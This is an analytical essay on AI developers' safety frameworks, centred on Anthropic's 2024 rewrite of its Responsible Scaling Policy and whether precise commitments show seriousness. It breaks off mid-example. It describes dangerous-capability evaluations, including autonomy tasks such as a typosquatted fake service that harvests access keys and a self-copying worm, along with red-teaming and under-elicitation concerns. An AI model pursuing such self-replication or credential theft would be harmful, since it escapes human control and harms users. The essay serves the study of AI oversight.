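# Precise AI Safety Commitments: A Sign of Seriousness or a Cause of Later Rewrites?

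## What do AI safety frameworks promise, and what makes a promise specific?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's document explaining how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers, and what it will do if it finds them. These dangers include helping someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. The frameworks mostly exclude everyday harms like bias and misinformation. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, wrote the first such framework and limited its promises to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

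Anthropic's AI safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own framework, applies it, and rewrites it when it chooses. This has led to a long-running disagreement about how precisely the promises should be worded. Some readers take exact promises as a sign that a company means to keep them. Others think that exact promises about risks nobody yet understands well only guarantee a later rewrite.

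### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop until those protections improved. Anthropic, advised by METR, had put v1.0 of its RSP into effect a week earlier, on September 19, 2023.

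Writing rules for dangers that did not exist yet was attractive partly for political reasons. METR expected the scheme to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since a developer would slow down only if tests turned up something dangerous. In a retrospective released with v3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had also hoped to force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, draw competitors into a "race to the top", and give lawmakers something to build on. METR warned from the start that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks.

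Competitors did follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number had more than doubled during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It was still twelve in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

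METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, but had not published a framework. They include Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. In July 2026, reviewers grading nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. The institute urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

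### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises a stated response if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later led the drafting of version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

He began with a "tripwire", the ability that should set off the response. His example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In the notes, he specified that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent.

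A developer whose model has this ability may offer it to users only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or keep the model. In practice, this probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear.

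It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would test whether novices with the model and some laboratory equipment could make the weapon, but nobody can run it. Developers instead give novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or, far more cheaply, ask the model exam-style questions. A model that fails easy questions is unlikely to be a useful adviser on the hard task, but passing them doesn't show that it would be. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, with safeguards taking effect when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

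### The parts of a commitment

A promise of this kind has at least eight parts, and a company can settle each one in advance or leave it open. The clauses below are invented examples for a model that might be good at hacking.

| Part | Open wording | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "serious hacking ability" | "breaking into a fully patched company network without human help" |
| Test | "appropriate evaluations" | "ten practice networks built by an outside firm, five attempts at each" |
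| Pass mark | "a concerning level of success" | "success on three or more of the ten networks" |
| Response | "stronger safeguards" | "no release until outside testers have tried for 200 hours to get hacking help from the model, and failed" |
| Deadline | "in good time" | "testing ends at least 14 days before release" |
| Who decides | "the company" | "the chief safety officer, whose refusal the chief executive cannot overrule" |
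| Exceptions | "unless circumstances warrant otherwise" | "only at the written request of a named government agency" |
| Changing the text | "we may update this policy" | "a board vote, after 30 days' public notice of the new wording" |

Real commitments mix the two columns, sometimes within a single definition. Anthropic's v1.0 sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A model could reach ASL-3, the level above the models of the day, by showing early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic set the threshold for this at 50 percent aggregate success on a list of tasks in an appendix. A model could also reach ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, but Anthropic did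 not quantify "substantially".

The same definition included a precise rule about how much effort to put into bringing out an ability. A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the ability or could gain it through further tuning and tools costing less than 1 percent of the original training cost. That rule affects the outcome as much as the pass mark does, because a model can fail a test when prompted with little effort and pass it with better tools.

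A promise can set an exact deadline and leave its content open. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It did not try to define ASL-4 sooner because, it said, a definition written so early "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It also promised to pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements of the relevant level. How much that promise would restrain the company in future therefore depended on requirements it had yet to write.

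The last three parts in the table get less attention than thresholds, but they can undo the rest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recorded that, under Anthropic's v2.2, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model needed stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund point to a narrow escape clause in v1.0 that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless competitor seemed about to cause a global disaster. METR had suggested some flexibility if others raced ahead, provided the developer openly admitted that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. All twelve companies in METR's December 2025 comparison described how they would update their frameworks, while nine gave conditions for halting a deployment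 and eight for halting development.

### Specific, rigid, stringent, legally binding

People who praise a "strong" commitment may be referring to any of four properties. Specificity is how fully the wording defines in advance what counts as keeping the promise. Rigidity is how hard it is for the company to change the promise or depart from it. Stringency is how much the promise requires the company to do or give up. Legal force is whether a court or regulator can act on a breach.

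Treaty scholars made most of these distinctions a generation ago. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) classified international agreements by how far they legally bind the parties, how precise they are, and how much authority they give third parties such as courts. They argued that each can vary independently of the others, and they treated stringency as a separate matter. For example, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise but expressly not binding, while the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general.

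A company can easily write an AI safety promise that is exact but requires almost nothing, such as "Before each release, two employees will spend one working day questioning the model about explosives, and we will publish the number of questions within 30 days." Anyone can check whether the company did this, but the company could keep the promise and still release a model that answers every question. It can just as easily write a promise that is demanding but vague, such as "We will not release a model that could make a catastrophe more likely." Taken literally, that might stop a company from releasing anything, but it contains no test or passing score, so two honest people could disagree about whether the company had broken it.

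Abbott and colleagues used speed limits to show that a precise rule can constrain people less than a vague one. If drivers on a road normally do 50 miles per hour, a limit of 55 changes nothing, but a sign telling them to drive slowly may bring them down to 40 if that is what they take "slowly" to mean. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their grading of AI frameworks, where a company can score well for defining a threshold even if it is set too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

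The treaty scholars argued that general wording usually lets the parties read a rule in their own favour, unless somebody else has the authority to interpret it. American antitrust law can use a phrase as general as "restraint of trade" because courts have spent more than a century deciding what it covers. In most international affairs there is no such court, and states interpret their own obligations. A voluntary AI framework is much closer to the international case, since the company that made the promise usually also judges whether it has kept it.

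A promise can be specific and stringent without being rigid, or hard to change. If the exact hacking clause from the table also said "The chief executive may amend this paragraph at any time," it would be just as specific and stringent, but the company could drop it in an afternoon. If changing "We will act responsibly" required a unanimous board and a year's notice, that promise would be rigid, but this would hardly matter because the company would never need to change something so vague. Arms control treaties often have a softer kind of exit, which lets a state withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

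Companies had safety frameworks before the law enforced them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, states have passed modest AI bills that mirror what the industry already does, while more demanding ones have stalled. The clearest example is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), most of which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework and comply with it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Fines run up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as one. A company legally bound by its own framework has a reason to write commitments that are hard to break. Bodansky raised the same worry about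 climate treaties in *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, because countries may promise less or stay out if a treaty is binding.

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers, which pushes them toward more specific wording. A company's best-known safety document may not be the one with legal force. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under California's SB 53, so changing its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically change the text that the state can enforce.

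### The two positions, and what would count as evidence

On the first view, specific and rigid commitments are a sign that a framework is binding. A company that names the test, the pass mark and the response lets outsiders see when it fails to comply, and would be foolish to do so unless it meant to comply. METR hoped in 2023 that adopting such a policy would be a "strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave. Stelling and colleagues mark down phrases like "may consider" because nobody can tell afterwards whether the company kept its word.

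On the second view, early precision mostly shows how willing a company was to guess. The science of testing for these dangers is only a few years old, so exact thresholds will turn out to be wrong, and the company will have to rewrite them whether or not it is sincere. When Anthropic announced v1.0, it said that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary. By 2026 it reported that the capability levels it had set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it expected.

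The main evidence for the first view would be decisions that a commitment's exact wording forced, such as a company delaying a release or paying for a safeguard it would otherwise have skipped. Evidence that companies with loosely worded commitments chose whichever reading suited them would also support it. If the second view is right, exact clauses should go out of date faster than loose ones in the same document, and the cause should be a flaw in the measurement, such as a test that stops separating safe models from dangerous ones or a threshold that turns out to mark nothing important.

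The number of times a company revises its framework doesn't show whether it was correcting mistakes or removing obstacles. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, from v1.0 to v3.4, including the October 2024 rewrite that gave the company more flexibility. Stelling and colleagues complain that outsiders often cannot tell why a framework changed when the company gives no reasons. The timing of a change helps somewhat. A company that rewrites a threshold while its models are still far below it has little to gain, but one that rewrites it in the week of a launch may be avoiding the requirements it would trigger.

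## What did Anthropic make more flexible in October 2024, and why?

On October 15, 2024, after thirteen months, Anthropic replaced v1.0 with v2.0, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The company kept its central promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but changed most of the rules for deciding what that promise required. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced".

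Anthropic had hinted at the change five months earlier. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it wrote that overly specific requirements were unlikely to last where research questions were still open. But the same post defended specificity too. Anthropic had tried to state in advance which test results would mean an intolerable risk, because clear commitments helped keep its standards from weakening under pressure to ship products. It accepted that the resulting thresholds might be "somewhat crude or arbitrary". In v2.0, the company mostly acted on its worry about specificity.

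### The two versions side by side

| Clause | v1.0 (September 2023) | v2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | ASL-3 applies once a model passes 50% of the tasks in an appendix | Doing a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks is a checkpoint for more testing and preparation |
| Weapons | Access would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | The model could "significantly" help people with basic technical training, compared with 2023 online resources |
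| Cyberattacks | One of the misuse risks that could trigger ASL-3 | Under continuing study, with no threshold |
| AI research | Mentioned as a possible ASL-4 ability | A threshold of its own, partly numerical |
| Showing that a model is below a threshold | Tests with a pass mark | An affirmative case that two executives approve |
| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of other improvements |
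| Effort to bring out abilities | The best known techniques, up to 1% of training cost | Enough to match a realistic attacker |
| Safety margin | Sixfold, in effective compute | Informal forecasts |
| ASL-3 safeguards | A list of measures | Outcomes that Anthropic must show |
| ASL-4 | Definition and tests due before training an ASL-3 model | Thresholds to follow, with a check against them before deploying a model that needs ASL-3 |
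| Escape clause | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Any developer that poses a serious risk by passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Outside review | No regular review | A review of procedure about once a year |

Anthropic also changed what "ASL" meant. In v1.0 the term covered both models and safeguards, so a model that reached ASL-3 in any way needed all the ASL-3 safeguards. In v2.0 it covered only safeguards, and a model that reached a threshold could need the security measures without the deployment measures.

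### The autonomy threshold

The most exact trigger in v1.0 concerned a model's ability to operate on its own. Anthropic listed five computer tasks that would each take a competent specialist roughly two to eight hours. One was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service at a misspelled web address and collect the access keys of customers who mistyped it. Another was to write a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The least harmful was to add an administrator page to Flask, a widely used web programming toolkit.

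A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought developers could easily improve on a 10 percent success rate. Each attempt could cost up to about $1,000, roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time. With five tasks, a model had to pass three to meet the 50 percent pass mark.

Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3 Opus and reported the results in the *Claude 3 Model Card*, its technical description of the models it released in March 2024. The testers used a version of the model that refused fewer requests. They sometimes set easier versions of the tasks, since a model that failed those would also fail the full ones. Opus failed at least three of the five tasks, so it stayed below the threshold. It passed a simplified version of the fake-service task that didn't require registering the misspelled address.

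It was never quite clear whether those five tasks were the threshold or just one way of measuring it. The definition of ASL-3 referred to the tasks in the appendix, but the appendix described them as placeholders that would "almost certainly change substantially". Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own policy by treating the 50 percent score as an early warning when, he said, v1.0 made that score the threshold itself. He withdrew the charge after another reader argued that the threshold covered all tasks of that kind and difficulty, and that the five were a sample.

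The pass mark was exact, but five tasks are too few to measure a model's pass rate precisely. Suppose a model could pass 60 percent of all such tasks. If Anthropic picked five at random, the model would pass two or fewer, and so look safe, about 32 percent of the time.

In v2.0 Anthropic kept the idea of software work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It dropped the list and the pass mark, and reaching this level no longer triggered ASL-3. By the time a model reached it, the company would only "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. It would also define further safeguards and start testing for a new, higher threshold on AI research.

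Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had set the original threshold to have one in place while it learned more about the threat. It now believed that these abilities did not require ASL-3. It gave no evidence for this, as one critic complained in a comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum copy of the announcement. But the explanation fits v1.0. Even in 2023, Anthropic thought that a model at this level was unlikely to survive on its own in the real world, and worried more about thieves stealing and improving it.

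The timing is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus solved 38 percent of problems on an internal coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 percent in June 2024, and an upgraded Sonnet solved 78 percent in October, the month v2.0 took effect. These problems differ from the five tasks, so we can't tell from the scores how close the October model came to the old threshold. But the skills behind that threshold were improving quickly when Anthropic removed it.

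### From set tests to an argued case

Under v1.0, a test score triggered the response, including any pause in training. Under v2.0, Anthropic instead had to make an affirmative case, with evidence, that the model was far enough below each threshold.

This began with a quick check of whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had tested fully. If it was, staff mapped out how someone might use it to cause a catastrophe, tested it, tried to bring out its hidden abilities, and forecast what further training or better tools might add. They put the results in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether its case was good enough. If they chose to deploy the model, they sent the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy.

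Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. Tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be triggered too early. Anthropic's most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

The new rule was stricter in one way. Under v1.0, a model that scored below the pass mark stayed at ASL-2. v2.0 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could make a convincing case that the model was below it, so weak or inconclusive tests would count against release.

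However, Anthropic also judged whether its own case was convincing. An outsider could compare a published score with the pass mark in v1.0, but has no similar way to check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, objected to the rewrite largely for this reason.

The critic on the forum went further, writing that the trigger now depended on the personal judgment of two executives, one of whom was a chief executive with strong commercial reasons to release models. Another reader replied that v1.0 had not fully specified its tests either, and that the executives would be judging a case their staff had already made. The critic accepted both points but still found the old triggers more objective.

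### How much v1.0 already left open

Anthropic had plenty of room for judgment under v1.0. If a model triggered a test, the company could conclude that the test was "overly conservative", write new ones and resume training. But it first had to pause training, study the model and confirm that the model was not close to the next level of risk. Before training resumed, it also had to update the published policy, which required the board's approval after consultation with the trust.

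Version 1.0 set no test thresholds for weapons or hacking, and Anthropic chose some when it tested Claude 3 Opus. In biology, the model would reach a threshold if people with less than expert knowledge answered advanced weapons-related questions more than 25 percent more accurately with it than with Google alone, or if it scored 25 percent better than Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of questions. But reaching a threshold would only lead experts to discuss whether the risk was real or the thresholds were too cautious.

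The hacking threshold depended partly on judgment. To reach it, a model had to succeed at least once in five tries in two of six categories, and security researchers also had to find that its work showed expert intuition. Opus scored 30 percent on one task that involved finding a software flaw. The advisers read the transcripts, saw that the model had needed substantial hints, and were not concerned.

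By June 2024, Anthropic planned to convene a council whenever a model scored above any of its preset limits. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, its testing leads and outside experts would decide whether the model needed more tests or stronger protection.

People were therefore interpreting the numbers well before v2.0. But under the older text, Anthropic had to stop training and publicly amend its policy before it could overrule a test. Under v2.0 it could change its tests without doing either.

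### Schedule, effort and margin

Both versions of the policy required new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also accounts for better methods. A model with four times the effective compute of an older one performs as if its developer had trained the older model with four times the computing power. Both versions also limited the time between tests. In v2.0, Anthropic lengthened that limit from three months to six because it had found that the shorter cycle made teams run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones.

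A six-month limit is as precise as a three-month one but less demanding. According to figures elsewhere in v2.0, the effective compute of leading models was growing almost twelvefold a year, excluding improvements made after training. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes nearly seven months, so the old three-month limit would usually have forced a test before the compute trigger did. The new limit would come due at about the same time as the trigger.

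The schedule did become vaguer in another respect, because Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due without defining "routinely". Stein-Perlman pointed out that if Anthropic checked every two months, it might check after five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half. He didn't expect Anthropic to exploit this, but he objected that he could no longer state clearly what it had committed to.

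Anthropic also removed the rule that counted abilities a developer could add for less than 1 percent of the training cost. Testers now had to match the resources of a realistic attacker and, at a minimum, give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools. A good argument for the change is that the old allowance grew with the cost of training, from $1 million for a $100 million run to $10 million for a $1 billion run, while attackers' budgets may not. But people can disagree about what is "realistic," whereas anyone with access to the accounts could check spending against a percentage.

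Anthropic replaced its sixfold safety buffer with informal forecasts. The buffer was meant to make tests flag a model before it became dangerous. Anthropic still hoped to set a precise buffer one day but did not think the science was mature enough.

### The safeguards

For an ASL-3 model, v1.0 called for red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic expected world-class specialists to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic. It also promised to keep records of the inputs and outputs of such models for at least 30 days.

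In v2.0, Anthropic instead had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get such help consistently. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it was not setting the number of hours or a pass mark, because the right pass mark depended on other defences, such as how quickly it could spot and repair a failure. That is reasonable, since a company that can close a gap within an hour may be able to tolerate a few more gaps.

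Anthropic still published some of the detail on the same day, in a plan that described four layers of protection against misuse and seventeen kinds of security control, including fake model weights to bait intruders. But it labelled these descriptions "non-binding". In v1.0, it had written "we commit" above a list of security themes and promised a fuller list once the research group RAND published a report on protecting model weights. RAND published the report in May 2024, according to a comment under Stein-Perlman's post, but the fuller list never appeared.

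Anthropic specified more exactly which attackers it had to stop from stealing model weights. They included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. The changelog lists this as a clarification, but it also lowered the standard, because under v1.0 states were not supposed to be able to steal an ASL-3 model's weights "without significant expense".

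Anthropic also said in the new security standard that it expected to need 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or related tasks. In May, it had reported that about 8 percent already did.

If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready when a model needed them, the two executives could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. One reader of the forum copy noted that nothing limited how long these could last. But the final fallback was firmer than before. If interim measures could not control the risk, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. Under v1.0, executives would only have met to decide whether deletion was justified.

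### The escape clause and other unlisted changes

The escape clause in v1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would have done so only in consultation with governments, and would have explained its decision publicly as far as possible.

Under a footnote in v2.0, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and posed a serious risk to the world as a result. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the danger would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including its own part in it, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The other developer could now be an ordinary commercial rival,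 and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first. Stein-Perlman thought the idea was sound, but wanted the company to have to state how many deaths a year it expected to be risking.

The changelog does not mention the wider escape clause, or that Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Under v2.0, Anthropic could train such a model first, and promised only to check it against "forthcoming" thresholds before deployment. The changelog also omits a change to Anthropic's promise to manage its finances so that it could support a pause in training. In v2.0, Anthropic promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

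Anthropic said the changelog described the most notable changes, and did not claim it was complete. But in v2.0, Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in future. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the main version history did not flag the removal of the ASL-4 promise. Obsolete later added that a marked-up document linked from the same page did discuss it.

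### What became more specific

Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. A model could reach it by doing the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic defined this acceleration as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to early 2024, in one year.

It calculated average progress by multiplying three estimated yearly gains: about 4.2-fold from growth in the computing power used to train leading models, 2.8-fold from better algorithms, and 3-fold from improvements made after training.

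4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Effective compute had therefore grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of that growth multiply together.

35 × 35 = 1,225

Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000. The threshold was met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model rose 1,000-fold in a year, or seemed likely to.

The result is uncertain because it depends on the 3-fold figure, which Anthropic called an informal estimate, and squaring the total magnifies any error in that figure. If the true figure were 2, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 550, and if it were 4, about 2,200. Elsewhere in v2.0, Anthropic said it would test at set time intervals because there was no precise measure of these same improvements.

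Stein-Perlman also pointed out that nobody can observe effective compute directly, so a company has to infer it from noisy test scores. By the time a 1,000-fold rise over the past year is visible, progress will already be faster than that. He added that if spending on computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, everything else must progress more than twice as fast. Algorithms and later improvements together had given about 8.4-fold growth a year. For the total to reach 1,225-fold with computing power still growing 4.2-fold, they would have to give about 290-fold, which means progressing roughly 2.7 times as fast.

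Anthropic also made its weapons threshold more specific. It considered attackers with a basic science education, funding and up to a year, and compared what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. It was still unsure exactly where to set the threshold, so it kept a list of worrying abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes. The public therefore cannot check the most precise part of the threshold, though this may be the right way to handle dangerous information.

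The policy gained the most detail on governance. Anthropic now had to write reports on capabilities and safeguards, publish summaries when it deployed a model, and reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. It promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to the board.

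The yearly outside review would check only whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, not "substantive outcomes". Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive would decide what it meant. Anthropic had become less exact about what result would oblige it to stop, although it now specified in more detail who must write, read and approve each document.

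### What the compliance review found

Along with v2.0, Anthropic published its first review of how well it had followed v1.0. The company found four lapses and judged that each posed minimal risk. It concluded that the policy needed to be more flexible and that the company needed to track its compliance better. Some of the lapses support this call for flexibility more than others.

Anthropic finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Staff had used the time to get better performance out of the model, which made the tests more informative. A one-week grace period would have covered the delay, but Anthropic doubled the interval to six months. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post suggested that the old wording was at fault because it implied that each round must finish within three months of the last, even though nobody could know how long a thorough round would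 take. That is a reason to reword the deadline, but the argument for six months depends on Anthropic's separate complaint that frequent testing made it harder to test well. Anthropic published no figures on that problem.

The company had also replaced its autonomy tasks without updating the policy. It probably did this when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, measuring autonomy by the model's ability to write code that passed preset checks. Anthropic said that the new tests were a better measure of two-to-eight-hour work, and that v1.0 was ambiguous about whether the change required an update. The lapse supports some flexibility, since the original tasks had fallen out of use within nine months, much as Anthropic had predicted in v1.0. But Anthropic could have let staff replace the tasks while keeping the pass mark and publishing each new list.

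Some tests lacked standard techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as best-of-N (collecting several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). Version 1.0 already called for the best techniques Anthropic knew, so a looser rule would only have excused the omission. Anthropic's remedy was to track such gaps systematically, which did not make the policy more flexible.

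Anthropic and its critics disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had badly underestimated its models. Stein-Perlman did not believe this, and quoted the company's earlier report on Claude 3 Opus, in which testers expected they had "substantially under-elicited" the model's abilities. A member of Anthropic's stress-testing team replied that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the model was too far below the thresholds for better methods to have taken it past them.

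The remaining lapse is the best argument for loosening the policy. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It explained that current techniques could not predict a model's abilities with that much confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. If so, v1.0 required a measurement that nobody at the company knew how to make, and better record-keeping would not have helped. The review does not explain how the tests in the other areas had met the same requirement. Anthropic considered the gap tolerable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

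## Why would precise commitments show that a company is serious?

After its first compliance review, Anthropic wanted more flexibility. The nonprofit SaferAI thought the company had already taken too much, and in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Update Makes a Step Backwards* (2024) it cut its rating of Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5.

### SaferAI's objection and the replies

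Henry Papadatos of SaferAI complained that Anthropic had moved from precise definitions to vague descriptions. In v2.0 the company named the abilities it would look for and the goals its safeguards should meet, but not the tests or the safeguards themselves. He thought this amounted to "trust us to handle it appropriately", and worried that Anthropic would shift its standards as its models improved.

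He had also expected the policy to become more specific over time. That seems reasonable, since a company's early rules are vague because it knows little, and after a year of testing it should be able to write down what works. If the rules get vaguer instead, the company may have learned less than it hoped, or learned something it would rather not be held to. Anthropic's explanation was closer to the first, since it said its best tests kept changing.

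Papadatos's main example was weaker than his general point. He compared v1.0's 50 percent pass mark for autonomy with v2.0's threshold for AI research and concluded that Anthropic no longer defined thresholds by numbers. But those thresholds concern different abilities, and the newer one includes a number, the 1,000-fold rise in effective compute. Comparing the old autonomy threshold with the checkpoint that replaced it would have supported his point better, because the checkpoint dropped the pass mark.

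In the comments under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one reader went through SaferAI's charge clause by clause and agreed that the threshold for AI research was much higher than the old autonomy threshold. The commenter found the weapons threshold about as strict as before, the deployment rules somewhat weaker, and the security rules no weaker, though vague in both versions. The commenter also agreed that the policy was vaguer overall, but doubted that v1.0 had contained the "precisely defined" thresholds and safeguards whose loss SaferAI criticized. Only the autonomy threshold had a number, and the tasks behind it seemed to be only examples.

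A critic on LessWrong retracted the claim that v1.0 had fixed its tests in advance. The critic suspected that Anthropic had been assessing the risk by subjective judgment all along, and was disappointed to see the company write that into its policy.

Stein-Perlman at first complained that the new security standard named themes instead of measures. He changed his mind after another commenter replied that v2.0 was more specific about what mattered, which was which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it would check that it could. Nobody yet knew which security measures would matter most, Stein-Perlman wrote, so a company that committed to particular ones would waste resources. He now preferred promises about results, but added that strong versions of these need outside auditors. The new security standard did commit Anthropic to planning audits of its security programme, and Anthropic expected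 these to include sample checks of whether its controls worked.

He still thought v2.0 failed the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses the catastrophic risks. A policy passes if it would keep people safe even at a company whose leaders didn't believe in the danger. Conscientious people can make a vague policy work, but exact wording matters more if the people in charge are not conscientious or stop being so.

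### Outsiders can see a breach

If a company promises to test every three months, an accuser only has to check the dates to show that it broke the promise, whereas a promise to test "in good time" leaves them arguing about what the phrase means. In 2024, Anthropic's own reviewers recorded a three-day delay. It had little to do with safety, but under looser wording even they would have had nothing to record.

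However, outsiders can check whether a company met a testing deadline only if they know when the tests took place. Anthropic found and published its 2024 lapses itself. An exact promise about events inside a company lets outsiders check only the company's account of those events.

Commenters under Stein-Perlman's post disagreed about what was preventing outside audits. One, apparently from Anthropic, said that no outside group could currently do a full audit and called the idea a "fabricated option". Stein-Perlman pointed out that METR had wanted to try but lacked the access. Someone writing for METR said that its staff were stretched, but that the companies' willingness to share information was the bigger obstacle. METR could review a company's testing plan, work through a checklist of good practice, or place an employee inside the company to observe, each of which would take less work than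 a full evaluation.

A company's own staff are better placed than any of these outsiders. Anthropic's policy used to require it to share its unredacted Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose, with all staff who held regular clearance. In July 2026, v3.4 of the policy changed this requirement to at least 200 employees. Both rules are exact and easy to verify, but the newer one allows Anthropic to show the full report to fewer people.

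Companies may also put more effort into the clauses that can be checked and less into the others. Anthropic's complaint about its three-month testing cycle fits this pattern, since anyone could count how often it tested but not judge how well.

### A promise that costs an insincere company more

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers could pick out able workers when they couldn't observe ability directly. Employers might infer ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people found the degree harder to earn. If everyone could earn it equally easily, employers couldn't use it to judge ability.

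A safety promise could work the same way. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to an AI company, through customers, recruits and patient regulators. To earn that reputation, the company considers promising not to release a model until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to get hacking help from it and failed.

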